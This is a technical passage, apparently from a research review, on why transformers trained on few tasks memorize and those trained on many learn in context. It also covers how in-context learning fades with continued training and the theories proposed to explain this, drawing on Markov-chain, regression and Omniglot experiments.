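Their explanation resembles the minimal model, but uses a weighted average instead of a sum. Suppose the network's prediction is θ times the prediction of circuit A plus (1 − θ) times that of circuit B. Training then shifts θ toward the circuit that currently gives the correct next state a higher probability. The error signal that trains each circuit is also proportional to that circuit's weight. A small early lead therefore grows, even if the circuit that falls behind would have predicted better in the end.

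Gibson and colleagues tested this by changing the learning speed of one circuit at a time. They first slowed the induction head by using only a tenth of the gradient that trains the first layer to attend to the previous state. This changes how fast the network learns but not what it can compute. The threshold roughly doubled, even though they trained the network ten times as long to allow for the slower learning.

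The other experiment sped up memorization by giving the second MLP a learned vector that identified the chain behind each sequence. The threshold rose about tenfold. This result is harder to interpret because the network no longer has to infer the chain from the sequence, which makes retrieval more accurate as well as faster.

Accuracy probably also contributes to the threshold in the unmodified network. Single-state retrieval, the first form of memorization to appear, distinguishes chains less reliably when there are many of them. Gibson and colleagues calculated that its loss on training sequences rises with M and eventually exceeds that of pair inference. Adding chains therefore makes this form of memorization less useful as well as slower.

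### What starts the induction head

The induction head copies the previous state in the first layer and matches it in the second. Each step seems useless without the other, which could stall training. Gibson and colleagues analyzed a transformer reduced to a few parameters and found two slight regularities in the data that get both steps started, which helps explain how quickly the head forms.

A random chain with ten states is in the same state as two steps earlier about 10.8% of the time, instead of 10%. The state before the current one is therefore a slightly better guess for the next state than the others, and the first layer begins to attend to it. Gibson and colleagues removed this regularity by redrawing the second-to-last state. As their theory predicted, attention to the previous state then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. Like the majority label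 in the copying task, the regularity contributes little to the final method but affects how soon that method appears.

The theory also predicts that the formation time is proportional to N / log N, where N is the sequence length, if the network predicts only the last state. Simulations with plain gradient descent match this scaling. The prediction fails for the optimizer and position encoding in the main experiments, so it cannot be used to calculate the threshold of 94.

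### About 7,000 Markov chains: a limit on storage

With somewhat more than 94 chains, the induction head forms first, but the network later moves on to retrieving stored chains, which lowers the training loss further. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from when the induction head formed to when the training loss fell below that of pair inference. A loss that low is possible only with stored information about the chains.

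The delay before memorization grew faster and faster with the number of chains, M. The curve fitted to it is the sum of a linear term and a term proportional to 1/(7,000 − M)², which quadruples between 3,500 and 5,250 chains and becomes infinite at 7,000. The growing delay was observed, but the threshold of 7,000 chains is an extrapolation, since no finite run can prove that a network would never memorize, and with many chains the training loss was still slowly falling.

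Another estimate comes from the share of chains that a network memorizes. Gibson and colleagues counted a chain as memorized if the network's loss on it was more than 0.001 below that of pair inference, a margin equal to the typical size of chance differences. Beyond about 256 chains, the networks memorized only some of them, and the share fell as M grew. A straight line through the results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains, roughly in line with the other estimate. This estimate relies on two extrapolations, because they also had to extend the learning curves to estimate the share each network would eventually memorize.

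If space were the only limit, a network with room for 500 chains could still store 500 out of 5,000, a share of 10%. If the share really falls to zero, networks trained on very many chains also store fewer in absolute terms. The difficulty would then include identifying or retrieving a chain among so many, not only finding space for each one.

To find the bottleneck, Gibson and colleagues returned to their reduced model without attention, in which one MLP is the encoder and another decodes the task vector. They looked for the number of chains at which the model stops predicting training sequences better than pair inference does.

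Adding a second layer to the encoder barely changed the limit. The limit grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, as long as the vector had fewer than about 100 numbers. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers lowered the limit by a factor of ten or more. Encoding the pairs is evidently easy compared with turning a task vector into the right probabilities. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that retrieval becomes much weaker when the MLPs are smaller.

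The reduced model's decoder has one more hidden layer than the corresponding MLP in the transformer, so the decoder's limits do not translate directly into the figure of 7,000. Gibson and colleagues therefore say only that capacity is the likely cause of the second threshold. For the first threshold, by contrast, they changed the speeds in the transformer itself.

| Number of chains | Learned first, after single-state inference | After much longer training |
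|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Retrieval of stored chains | Retrieval of stored chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Pair inference | Retrieval of at least some chains |
| Above about 7,000 (extrapolated) | Pair inference | Pair inference |

Gibson and colleagues point to a similar pattern in diffusion models, which generate images and other data. These models generalize early in training and memorize their training data later. Beyond a limit that depends on the model, they do not memorize at all.

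### Which threshold is the one in regression?

The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found in regression resembles the second threshold for Markov chains more than the first. In their long runs, networks trained on few tasks approached ridge regression before they turned toward dMMSE. Networks trained on between 94 and 7,000 Markov chains make a similar reversal. The regression threshold therefore seems to separate networks that return to memorizing during the experiment from those that don't.

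The timing is harder to compare. Up to 1,024 tasks, the turn toward dMMSE came at a time proportional to M^0.47, which is finite for any number of tasks M, but this rule failed with more tasks. The delay may have become infinite at some number of tasks, as in the curve Gibson and colleagues fitted, or it may only have become longer than the runs, as Wurgaft and colleagues' results suggest.

It is also uncertain whether capacity sets the regression threshold. The effect of size on the small network is consistent with a capacity limit. Widening the standard network had no effect, but Raventós and colleagues varied depth only in the small one. Since decoder depth strongly affected the storage of Markov chains, the standard network could still lack capacity that extra width does not provide.

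Lu and colleagues calculated the final weights of linear attention directly, without following training, so a race during training cannot explain why the switch occurs at one task per coefficient. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the switch stays at this point when the training tasks vary more in some directions than in others, whatever tasks the test uses. Linear attention is an extreme case of limited capacity because it cannot pick out individual stored tasks.

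*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) follows the losses of a simplified model during training. The training loss always falls. As in the regression experiments, further training raises the loss on new tasks when there are few training tasks and steadily lowers it when there are many. The paper places the boundary roughly where the error on new tasks is six times the error on training tasks. Tasks with more coefficients require more training tasks for the same performance.

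## Does in-context learning last if training continues?

In-context learning often does not last. A transformer can learn to solve new tasks from examples and then lose much of that ability later in the same run, while its training loss keeps falling. Researchers call this transience. The most extensive study of it used Omniglot images, but it also occurs in regression, with Markov chains and in several other problems.

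### Fifty million steps

Chan and colleagues stopped training their image networks after 500,000 steps. When many training sequences had no match for the query among the labeled images, in-context learning sometimes faded within that time, because the network cannot answer such sequences by copying and has to learn the labels. They saw no decline when every sequence contained a match.

Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long, on sequences that all contained a match. A network that copied labels perfectly could therefore answer every training sequence without storing any labels. Their standard network had 12 layers and 64 numbers per position, and the data consisted of 1,600 characters with 20 drawings each.

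The table gives one example sequence from training and one from each of the two tests. Each letter stands for a drawing of a character, and the number after it is its label.

| Sequence | Eight labeled images | Query | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Y 24, X 23, C 7, X 23, Y 24, D 12, Y 24, X 23 | X | 23, by copying or by recall |
| In-context test | Y 0, X 1, Y 0, Y 0, X 1, X 1, Y 0, X 1 | X | 1, only by copying |
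| In-weights test | D 12, F 5, Y 24, C 7, G 31, B 1, H 40, E 18 | X | 23, only by recall |

On the in-context test, where guessing is right half the time, accuracy rose well above 50%, peaked some time after step 500,000, and then slowly fell back toward 50%. Accuracy on the in-weights test rose slowly over the same period. The training loss fell throughout, and a second random seed produced the same pattern. Chan and colleagues had stopped training before the peak, so their curves did not show the decline.

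The network already answered the training sequences with 100% accuracy, but its loss could still fall because logarithmic loss decreases as the network assigns more probability to the right label. Raising that probability from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the loss from 0.010 to 0.001.

The network was not memorizing whole sequences. Over 50 million steps of 32 sequences each, it trained on about 1.6 billion of the roughly 2 × 10²⁷ possible sequences. But each of the 32,000 drawings appeared about 450,000 times, always with the same label.

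The slow rise on the in-weights test probably understates how much the network had stored. The right label always appears in the context during training but never in this test. Singh and colleagues therefore tried a version in which the right label appears next to the wrong character, for example B 23. Networks did better on this version and began to improve sooner, so they were evidently combining what they had stored with the labels in the context.

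### What speeds up or delays the decline

Singh and colleagues varied the network and the data to see whether the decline would go away.

| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect | About equally fast |
| More numbers per position | Higher | Slower |
| 10, 15, then 20 drawings per character | Higher each time | Faster |
| 12,800 characters instead of 1,600 | Higher | Slower |
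| Zipf exponent 1 instead of 0 | Much later | Slow |
| Zipf exponent 2 | In-context learning never appears | – |

More data of either kind raised the peak at first, but new characters helped more than new drawings. Singh and colleagues compared two training sets of 256,000 images each, one with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each, the other with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings of each. The set with more characters gave a higher peak and a slower decline. The set with more drawings gave a lower peak and a faster decline than the standard set of 1,600 characters with 20 drawings each, so too many drawings per character can harm in-context learning. More characters probably help because each one appears less often, so the model memorizes its label more slowly.

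A similar argument applies to unequal frequencies. With a Zipf exponent of 1, most characters are rare, and in-context learning took much longer to peak. With an exponent of 2, the most common character accounts for about 61% of the images and the ten most common for 94%. A network can then label nearly every image by memorizing a handful of labels, and the network trained on this data never learned to copy labels from the context.

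To move closer to language, Singh and colleagues replaced the images with token embeddings, the vectors that represent words and parts of words inside a language model. They took these from four sizes of Meta's LLaMA model and grouped similar ones into 3,200 classes of five. One class contained several spellings of "flag", and another contained "Britain", "England" and "Madrid". They built two data sets from each model, and in-context learning faded on all eight. It also peaked lower and faded sooner than with images, which one might expect because the data set had 16,000 items instead of 32,000. With one choice of initial weights, it never appeared. The network still labeled single items rather than predicting text, so this experiment only tests a different kind of input.

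### A penalty on large weights

The most effective remedy was L2 regularization, which adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a coefficient, to the loss. Singh and colleagues found that larger coefficients slowed the decline, and that with a large enough coefficient there was no decline for as long as they trained. In some of these runs, accuracy on the in-weights test rose and then fell instead. They infer that copying requires smaller weights than storing the labels.

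This worked only up to a penalty coefficient of about 0.0001. With stronger penalties, in-context learning faded again, and the networks did not learn to recall labels either.

The penalty's effect also depended on which weights it covered. Penalizing the MLPs alone reduced the decline, as did penalizing the part of the network that encodes the images, but penalizing the attention layers alone did not stop it. This fits other evidence that transformers store associations largely in their MLPs.

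Regularization changes the training objective, which otherwise rewards only accurate prediction. With it, the networks that kept in-context learning recalled few labels or none. To get both abilities in one network, Singh and colleagues had to stop training at the right moment.

### Forgetting in regression

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) repeated the regression experiment of Raventós and colleagues with the same network size and number of training steps (500,000). It tracked the error on new tasks during training and found four patterns.

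| Training tasks (M) | Error on new tasks during training | Closest predictor at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | Never improves | dMMSE |
| 16 to 64 | Falls somewhat, then rises | dMMSE |
| 128 to 2,048 | Falls to the level of ridge regression, then rises | Between dMMSE and ridge |
| 4,096 to about a million | Falls to the level of ridge regression and stays there | Ridge |

Panwar and colleagues call the rise in error "forgetting". With 256 tasks, for example, the network at its best point in training matched ridge regression with either one or fifteen examples in context. By the end of training, it had moved about halfway toward the memorizing predictor, but its error on the training tasks had not risen.

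Despite the result in the last row, networks trained on 4,096 tasks may still forget. Raventós and colleagues found that networks trained on 1,024 to 16,384 tasks moved away from ridge regression when trained on up to four times as much data. Panwar and colleagues may have stopped training their networks with 4,096 to 16,384 tasks too early to see this, or the drift may have been too small to show in the error.

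Panwar and colleagues saw forgetting at every learning rate they tried, whether or not the rate changed during training, though the extent varied. They also saw it with nonlinear functions, such as weighted sums of ten products of input coefficients.

With 128 training tasks, the error on new tasks ended further above ridge regression's when the tasks had 16 coefficients than when they had 8 or 3. The higher dimension could explain this even if the network moved no further toward memorizing. In three dimensions, 128 stored vectors cover the space fairly well, so even a network that relies on them entirely makes modest errors on new tasks. In 16 dimensions, the nearest stored vector is usually a poor approximation of the new task's coefficients, so the same network would make larger errors.

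Larger networks lost more of their in-context learning when there were 256 to 2,048 tasks, but size had no clear effect with fewer tasks. On images, wider networks lost in-context learning more slowly. Network size therefore has no consistent effect on the decline.

The number of tasks also does not by itself determine when forgetting starts. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on different sets of 256 regression tasks. They adjusted the sets to have the same average and the same spread in every direction, but let them differ in kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are. The network soon began to memorize when trained on an ordinary random set. It began later on a symmetric set with 30% of the usual deviation from a bell curve's kurtosis, and it had not begun by the end of the run on a symmetric set with no such deviation.

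### Markov chains and simpler networks

Park and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a network on 128 Markov chains. After about 600 steps, when the induction head formed, the network's error dropped sharply on both the training chains and new ones. From then on, its error on the training chains kept falling while its error on new chains rose. The run lasted about 108,000 steps, so the network performed best on new chains very early and got worse at them for most of the run.

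This happened mostly with 32 to 1,024 chains. With very few chains, the network never became good at new ones, and with 2,048 it kept the general method until training stopped.

Wurgaft and colleagues found that in-context learning can fade even in a one-layer transformer trained on an urn problem, for which the network does not form induction heads.

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, reproduced it with one layer of softmax attention, the standard kind, followed by an MLP. Each of their tasks consists of five random directions in three-dimensional space, one per class. Every point on a sphere belongs to the class whose direction is closest. The network receives 30 labeled points, six from each class, and has to classify another point. A new task uses five new directions.

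With only two training tasks, in-context learning never appeared. With 4, 8 or 16, it appeared and then faded, and with 512 or 2,048 it was more persistent. In the run with 16 tasks, accuracy on those tasks kept improving while accuracy on new tasks fell.

Because this network is so small, Dragutinović and colleagues could also read its method from the attention weights. At the peak, the weights resembled a solution they had derived, in which the answer is a weighted vote of the labeled points, with points closer to the query counting more. By the end of training, the weights no longer resembled this solution. Accuracy fell because the network had changed its method.

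### The reverse of grokking

Singh et al. and Panwar et al. both contrast these results with grokking, in which a model memorizes first and generalizes much later. In transience, the order is reversed. Continued training can therefore improve generalization or destroy it, depending on the problem.

Grokking and transience also concern different kinds of generalization. Studies of grokking usually test a network on unseen examples of its training task, while transience concerns new tasks. A network that has lost its in-context learning still does very well on new sequences from its training tasks and keeps improving, so tests that use only such sequences would not reveal the loss. Singh and colleagues warn that developers could lose in-context learning without noticing, and recommend testing for it throughout training.

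Penalties on large weights favor the general solution in both cases. They often speed up grokking. In the image experiments, they preserved copying while recall declined, which is closer to the order of events in grokking. But weight decay did not make Kirsch and colleagues' networks generalize once they had memorized their tasks.

### What fades, and for how long one has to watch

In the image experiments, a network that has lost in-context learning no longer looks up the query's label in the examples. In the regression and Markov chain experiments, the network keeps using the examples, but increasingly to recognize a task it has memorized. Under the broader definition of in-context learning, which includes task recognition, these networks lose only the ability to handle new tasks.

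Networks also often keep some of their ability to learn in context. The regression networks trained on 128 to 2,048 tasks still did better on new tasks than dMMSE at the end of training.

The choice of test can affect whether fading is visible. Singh and colleagues also did shorter runs with 12,800 characters, using images already encoded by a separately trained network. In these runs, accuracy on their stricter in-context test, which swaps two learned labels, rose above 50% and then fell. Accuracy on the ordinary in-context test did not decline, but that test allows only the labels 0 and 1 as answers, so it can't select a stored label such as 23 even if the network has begun to give it a higher probability.

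A flat curve is also weak evidence that in-context learning is permanent, because most training schedules lower the learning rate over time. In the image experiments, the rate at step 50 million was less than a hundredth of its maximum, so any further change would have been slow. The same caution applies to the regularized networks, which kept in-context learning until training stopped but might have lost it with more training.

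Gibson and colleagues expect pair inference to last indefinitely above about 7,000 Markov chains, but they infer this from how the delay grows below that number. Even a long training run can be misleading. Turnbull and Simon trained a network with fixed, random internal features on just four regression tasks. Each task had three coefficients, and the tasks were chosen to be equally spread in all directions. The network learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly and showed no sign of memorizing after a billion training sequences, but according to their theory, it would eventually memorize the four tasks.

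## Why would a transformer learn the general method first and the memorized tasks later?

The most developed explanation is that the general method is simpler than a large set of memorized tasks, so a network learns it sooner, and that the memorized tasks later replace it because they predict the training data slightly better. This explanation fits regression and several other problems well, but it does not cover what happens inside the network. In the one case researchers have examined closely, the two solutions shared parts, and the memorizing solution helped the general one to form.

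An explanation has to cover both why the general method appears first and why it later disappears. A preference for simple solutions explains only the first, and the lower training loss of the memorized tasks explains only the second. Gradient descent moves the weights in whichever direction lowers the loss from where they are, so a solution that is quick to reach can come first even when a better one exists.

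### A detour on the way to memorization

Carroll and colleagues made this detour visible by comparing whole training runs. They trained the same two-layer network from the same initial weights on sets of 1 to 32,768 regression tasks, with a separate run for each set. Each set contained all the smaller ones, so one task belonged to every set. They recorded each network's predictions on 512 sequences from that task at about 2,200 points in training. Each run is then a path through a space with 8,192 dimensions, one per prediction. They used principal component analysis to find the few directions along which these paths vary most.

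The second of these directions roughly separated ridge regression from dMMSE, although the analyzed data included neither predictor. Networks trained on few tasks went straight to dMMSE. As the number of tasks grew, the path bent further toward ridge before turning to dMMSE, and the turn came later. Networks trained on 16 tasks did best on new tasks after about 2,600 steps, compared with 9,200 steps for 64 tasks and 14,700 for 128. With 362 tasks or more, the path ended at ridge.

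This kind of analysis can produce smooth bends even from random movement, and the first two directions account for only 27.5% of the variation. Carroll and colleagues treat the bends as meaningful because the error on new tasks reaches its minimum at the same points.

### A measure of complexity

Their explanation comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. In this theory, each solution has a score that depends on the number of training examples, n, and the solution with the lowest score is the most probable:

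score = n × loss + λ × log n

Here λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of the solution's complexity. The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows much more slowly, so complexity matters most when there are few examples.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the memorizing solution has a loss 0.01 lower than the general one but a λ that is 20 higher. After 1,000 examples, its lower loss gives it an advantage of 10 points, but its complexity carries a penalty of 138. After 100,000 examples, the advantage is 1,000 points and the penalty is 230. The memorizing solution becomes favored at about 19,800 examples, or at about 42,600 if the loss gap is only 0.005. Adding tasks shrinks the loss gap and makes the memorizing solution more complex, and both effects delay the switch.

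The coefficient λ roughly measures how many weights must have precise values for a solution to work. If many different changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same, λ is low. To estimate λ, Carroll and colleagues let a trained network's weights move randomly near their trained values, with a pull toward low loss, and measured how much the loss rose on average.

The estimates support part of the explanation. Among networks that ended at dMMSE, λ rose with the number of tasks, and it exceeded the λ of ridge networks from about the point where networks start to learn ridge before dMMSE. Below that point, dMMSE is more accurate than ridge and also simpler, because a few stored vectors are less complex than a regression algorithm. This would explain why networks trained on very few tasks never learn the general method.

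But λ stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, although the explanation requires it to keep growing. Carroll and colleagues suspect that those networks only partly implement dMMSE. With several hundred tasks, no network ends training at dMMSE, so dMMSE's complexity can't be measured there. During training, λ jumped when the network moved away from ridge for some numbers of tasks but not others.

A larger gap between the theory and the experiment is that the score describes ideal Bayesian inference from n examples, whereas training by gradient descent is a different process. Carroll and colleagues use the theory as an analogy and say that the principle behind real training is still unknown.

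### Predicting the switch with three fitted numbers

Wurgaft and colleagues turned a similar tradeoff into a formula that can be checked against a network's actual predictions. They describe the network's output as a weighted average of the memorizing and the generalizing predictor. The weight on the memorizing predictor is σ(η) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), with

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

The quantity η is the logarithm of the odds in favor of memorizing after N training steps.

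| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| ΔL | How much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks | Calculated from the two predictors |
| ΔK | How much more complex the memorizing predictor is | Compressed file sizes, each raised to the power β |
| α | How far the network falls short of an ideal learner in its use of data | Fitted |
| β | How heavily the network penalizes complexity | Fitted |
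| γ | How strongly the loss gap counts | Fitted |

The ideal measure of a predictor's complexity would be the length of the shortest program that computes it, but nobody can calculate this in general. Wurgaft and colleagues instead wrote a program for each predictor, added the data it needs, compressed the result with several tools and used the size of the smallest file. The memorizing predictor's file contains a table of all M tasks, so it grows with M, unlike the generalizing predictor's file. For an ideal learner, every training step would count equally and the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Real networks get diminishing returns from training, with loss tending to fall as a power of training time, and the exponent 1 − α accounts for this.

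For example, let α be 0.5, γ × ΔL be 0.1 and ΔK be 10. Then η = 0.1 × √N − 10, and the memorizing predictor has a weight of 0.7% after 2,500 steps, 50% after 10,000 and 99.3% after 22,500. The network would look like a general learner for thousands of steps and then switch to memorizing fairly quickly.

Setting η to zero gives the time at which the general method loses its lead:

N* = (ΔK / (γ × ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

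When α = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so quadrupling the ratio of the complexity gap to the loss gap makes fading take 16 times as long. In the example, that means 160,000 steps instead of 10,000. Adding tasks widens the complexity gap and narrows the loss gap, so the formula predicts that fading time grows faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this growth with urns.

They tested the formula on urns, linear regression and a classification task similar to Nguyen and Reddy's, in 72 combinations of sequence length, number of dimensions and MLP width. For each combination, they trained networks on 11 different numbers of tasks and fitted a single set of values for α, β and γ to all of them, using 80% of the pairs of M and N and keeping the rest for testing. In regression, the formula's predictions matched the networks' with an average R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.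 The fit was about as good for urns and slightly weaker for classification, with an average agreement of 0.92. Removing any of the three numbers made the fit worse. Without α, for instance, the formula predicts that networks memorize far earlier than they do.

Three numbers are very few to fit this much data. Park and colleagues' weighted average of algorithms needs new weights for every pair of M and N, which here would often take more than 900 numbers for each combination. The good fit is therefore strong evidence that the switch depends on M and N in roughly this way.

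The formula is weaker evidence about the cause. Its three numbers have to be fitted again for each setup, so it cannot predict where a new network will switch. File size is also a crude guide to what is simple for a transformer. In three classification setups, networks with few training items memorized them even though the two programs were about equally long, and the formula failed until Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the general program by five. They also acknowledge that the formula does not explain how gradient descent comes to favor simple solutions. Nguyen and Reddy's race offers one mechanism, since memorizing more takes longer.

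### The final strategy still needs the context

Both tradeoffs treat the two solutions as separate rivals. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined the circuits in a small network and found that the rivals overlap. ("Coopetition" is a term from game theory for competitors who also cooperate.)

Their transformer had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. It trained on 12,800 Omniglot characters with fixed labels. Each sequence contained two labeled images and a query, and one of the two images showed the same character as the query. The network first learned to copy labels from the context and later lost this ability, as in the longer image experiments.

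In those earlier experiments, networks did better on the recall test if the right label appeared somewhere in the context, even beside the wrong character. The small network's final strategy depended almost entirely on this. When the right label stood next to the wrong character, the network chose it over the other label in the context 98.7% of the time. When the right label was missing, accuracy reached only 0.08%, even in a run 16 times as long. The network had stored which label belongs to which character, but it could use these pairings only to choose between labels in the context. Singh and colleagues call this label selection "context-constrained in-weights learning".

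In both copying and label selection, the query attends to one of the context labels in the second layer, and the network outputs that label. The two differ in what the first layer has written at the label's position.

- During copying, the two layers form an induction head. Each label attends to the image before it, and the query finds the label whose image resembles it.
- During label selection, each label attends to itself. The first layer probably converts it into a typical picture of the character it belongs to, and the query finds the label whose typical picture resembles it.

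Singh and colleagues could not confirm directly that the first layer produces such typical pictures, but they tested whether the second layer stays the same by combining weights from different points of one training run. They joined the first layer from each saved checkpoint to the second layer from the end of training. After an initial flat phase, these hybrids behaved much like the original network at every checkpoint, and copied labels whenever the original did. Then they fixed the first layer at one checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones, which barely changed the behavior. The switch from copying to label selection therefore happens almost entirely in the first layer.

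### How the slower strategy helps the faster one

The two strategies don't seem to only compete, because copying was learned faster when label selection was also possible. Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, so that stored labels were useless and only copying worked. The network got stuck on a long plateau, whereas copying had appeared quickly on the ordinary data, which also allowed label selection.

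They then repeated the training on randomly reassigned labels, but with the second layer and output weights fixed to those from a finished ordinary run. This time the network learned to copy quickly. That could have been because the ordinary run had itself passed through a phase of copying, so they trained another network on data where only label selection works and used its second layer instead. Copying still formed with weights saved after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences, but not with earlier or later ones. Singh and colleagues think the later weights had become too specialized.

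An induction head needs both layers at once. Label selection needs only one, as a separate one-layer network showed, so it can plausibly start to shape the second layer on its own. To copy, the model then has to learn only the first layer's part. Label selection does not depend on copying, since it still developed when Singh and colleagues disabled copying by preventing the first layer from attending to the previous item.

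This help lasts only until the network has fully learned label selection. Networks trained briefly on label selection alone still went through a phase of copying when they moved to ordinary data, but networks trained on it for longer never did. With few characters and few drawings of each, copying never appeared even on ordinary data, presumably because the network learned the labels too fast.

This picture differs from Nguyen and Reddy's model, in which recall and copying are separate and memorizing can only slow copying down. The difference may come from the networks, because copying in Nguyen and Reddy's task needs a single attention layer and doesn't have to wait for a second part. Their items also have only two possible labels, and both are almost always among the 100 in the context, so their tests could not have distinguished recall from label selection.

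### Making in-context learning last

Singh and colleagues summarized these interactions in a model with four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d. The lists b and c stand for the shared second layer, a for the first layer's role in copying and d for its role in label selection. Each strategy works only if the product of its three lists is close to a target. Writing E_copy for the error of a, b and c, and E_select for the error of d, b and c, the loss is

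loss = (E_copy + μ) × E_select + κ × |a|² × |d|²

Because the two errors are multiplied, reducing either one lowers the loss. The constant μ gives copying a small disadvantage, since the first part of the loss can reach zero only through label selection. The last term penalizes having both a and d, because the same first-layer heads cannot fully perform both functions. Copying is faster to learn because the list a has 20 numbers, while d has 160.

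In simulations, a, b and c form first and the copying error drops. The list d develops slowly, with b and c already in place. As d grows, the penalty pushes a back to zero and the copying error rises again. Singh and colleagues built these ingredients in deliberately, so the rise and fall of copying by itself proves little. But the simulation also produced a brief setback in label selection just as copying peaks, which they had not planned. They then rechecked the transformer's loss curves and found the same setback.

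The model also predicts that copying will not fade if μ is zero, because it is then as good as label selection in the end and is learned faster. In the image task, copying has a disadvantage because the query and its match are different drawings of the same character, so the comparison can fail. Label selection compares the query with a fixed standard instead. Singh and colleagues therefore used the same drawing for the query and its match, while keeping 20 drawings of each character in the training set. Copying then lasted until training ended. It also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer network with MLPs, although the comparison run with different drawings had not completely lost it either.

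This helps explain why, in the earlier image experiments, adding more drawings of each character raised the peak of in-context learning but also sped up its decline. Variety across sequences makes labels harder to store, which favors copying, but differences between the query and its match within a sequence make copying less reliable. Using the same drawing for the query and its match removes only the second effect.

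### Common items first, rare items later

*Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also bases its explanation on the accuracy of the two strategies. (Stephanie Chan led the 2022 image experiments.) Its model has a table that stores an estimate for every item, an in-context predictor that averages the labels in the context weighted by similarity to the query, and a gate that selects between the two for each input.

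The stored estimate improves each time its item occurs. One estimator adds one half to the count of every label. With ten possible labels and no errors in the data, it gives the right label a probability of 25% after one observation, 70% after ten and 96% after a hundred. The in-context predictor always makes some error, because irrelevant labels in the context keep some weight. In one example, where four of the eight labels in the context are irrelevant, the predictor's loss cannot fall below about 0.13. The stored estimate achieves a lower loss after roughly 30 observations.

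The model sees enough examples of a common item to memorize it early in training, but needs much longer for a rare one. In-context learning should therefore appear where data is scarce and fade for each item as the model sees more examples of it. The gate that chooses between the in-context and memorized predictors has no access to future data, but each new training example tests both predictors before they are trained on it. Bryan Chan and colleagues proved that with standard gradient-based updates, the average loss approaches that of the best choice in hindsight.

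Experiments tested the idea on two-layer transformers with ten classes of noisy vectors, where five common classes supplied 90% of the queries. One labeled example preceded each query, and in 90% of the sequences it belonged to the query's class. The test for in-context learning changed the labels so that recall gave the wrong answer. As the training set grew from 64 examples to about a million, in-context learning disappeared for the common classes first and for the rare ones later. In between, the same network recalled common classes and used the context for rare ones. With 95 rare classes instead of five, in-context learning persisted at larger training set sizes. With twice as much noise in the vectors, it never faded, because recall remained unreliable.

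One result from Bryan Chan and colleagues contradicts the theory. They also trained an ordinary transformer and two reference networks on Omniglot images with heavy noise. One reference network could only recall, and the other always had a match in its context. The recall network never became more accurate than the other reference network, but the ordinary transformer still lost in-context learning as the training set grew, so relative accuracy cannot be the only cause.

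The limit on the in-context predictor's accuracy is also partly assumed, because the model restricts how sharply attention can focus on the best match. If copying can be perfect, the theory does not explain why it would fade, and Bryan Chan and colleagues leave that case open. The experiment with identical drawings suggests that copying in the earlier image experiments was not quite perfect, even though every sequence contained a match.

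### A penalty on the copying circuit

In Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model, copying fades when a penalty on large weights acts more strongly on the attention head than on the MLP, and the same holds in their transformer. Without a penalty, copying does not fade, because once the network copies well, its errors are so small that the MLP almost stops memorizing, while the attention head's output weight w keeps growing, ever more slowly.

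After copying has developed, the loss in the model is approximately

loss ≈ u × e^(−w) + ½ × ρ × w²

where ρ is the strength of the penalty and u measures how much the MLP has yet to memorize. If the MLP is still guessing, u is 1, and it approaches zero as the MLP learns the labels. The loss is lowest where w × e^w = u/ρ. The table shows the result for ρ = 0.001. Its last column gives the probability of the right label if the prediction came from the attention head alone.

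| Not yet memorized (u) | Best value of w | Right label, from copying alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 85% |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 52% |

As the MLP takes over, a large w no longer reduces the error enough to offset its penalty, and copying accuracy falls back to chance.

This may still be consistent with the long image experiments, even though a general penalty on large weights preserved in-context learning there. Penalizing the MLPs makes labels harder to store, which would explain why penalizing them alone reduced the decline in in-context learning, while penalizing the attention layers alone did not stop it. Nguyen and Reddy caution that the effects of one penalty on several circuits are hard to separate in a larger network.

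However, a penalty cannot be the general cause of fading. Carroll and colleagues used no weight decay, and their regression networks still moved from ridge to dMMSE. The image networks also lost in-context learning without a penalty.

### Does enough diversity make the general method permanent?

Raventós and colleagues found that above the diversity threshold, more training only brought networks closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues say their own runs refute this. With 256 and 512 regression tasks, their networks seemed to have settled on the general method but kept moving toward the memorizing predictor, as measured by relative distance.

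The two observations are compatible. Suppose the generalizing and memorizing predictors are 0.15 apart, and a network starts 0.10 from the generalizing predictor and 0.20 from the memorizing one. Its relative distance is 0.17, on the scale where 0 means generalizing and 1 means memorizing. Later the network is 0.06 from the generalizing predictor and 0.14 from the memorizing one. It is now closer to both, but its relative distance has risen to 0.23. Raventós and colleagues would point to the fall from 0.10 to 0.06, and Wurgaft and colleagues to the rise from 0.17 to 0.23.

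Their real disagreement is about how such a run would continue. Wurgaft and colleagues think every network they examined would probably turn away from the generalizing predictor eventually. For 256 or 512 tasks, this may not contradict the earlier study. The smaller network of Raventós and colleagues also turned back toward dMMSE in long runs with up to 1,024 tasks, which is below its threshold. The two setups differ in noise and number of examples, so their thresholds need not be the same, but a drift at 512 tasks is weak evidence about what happens at 30,000.

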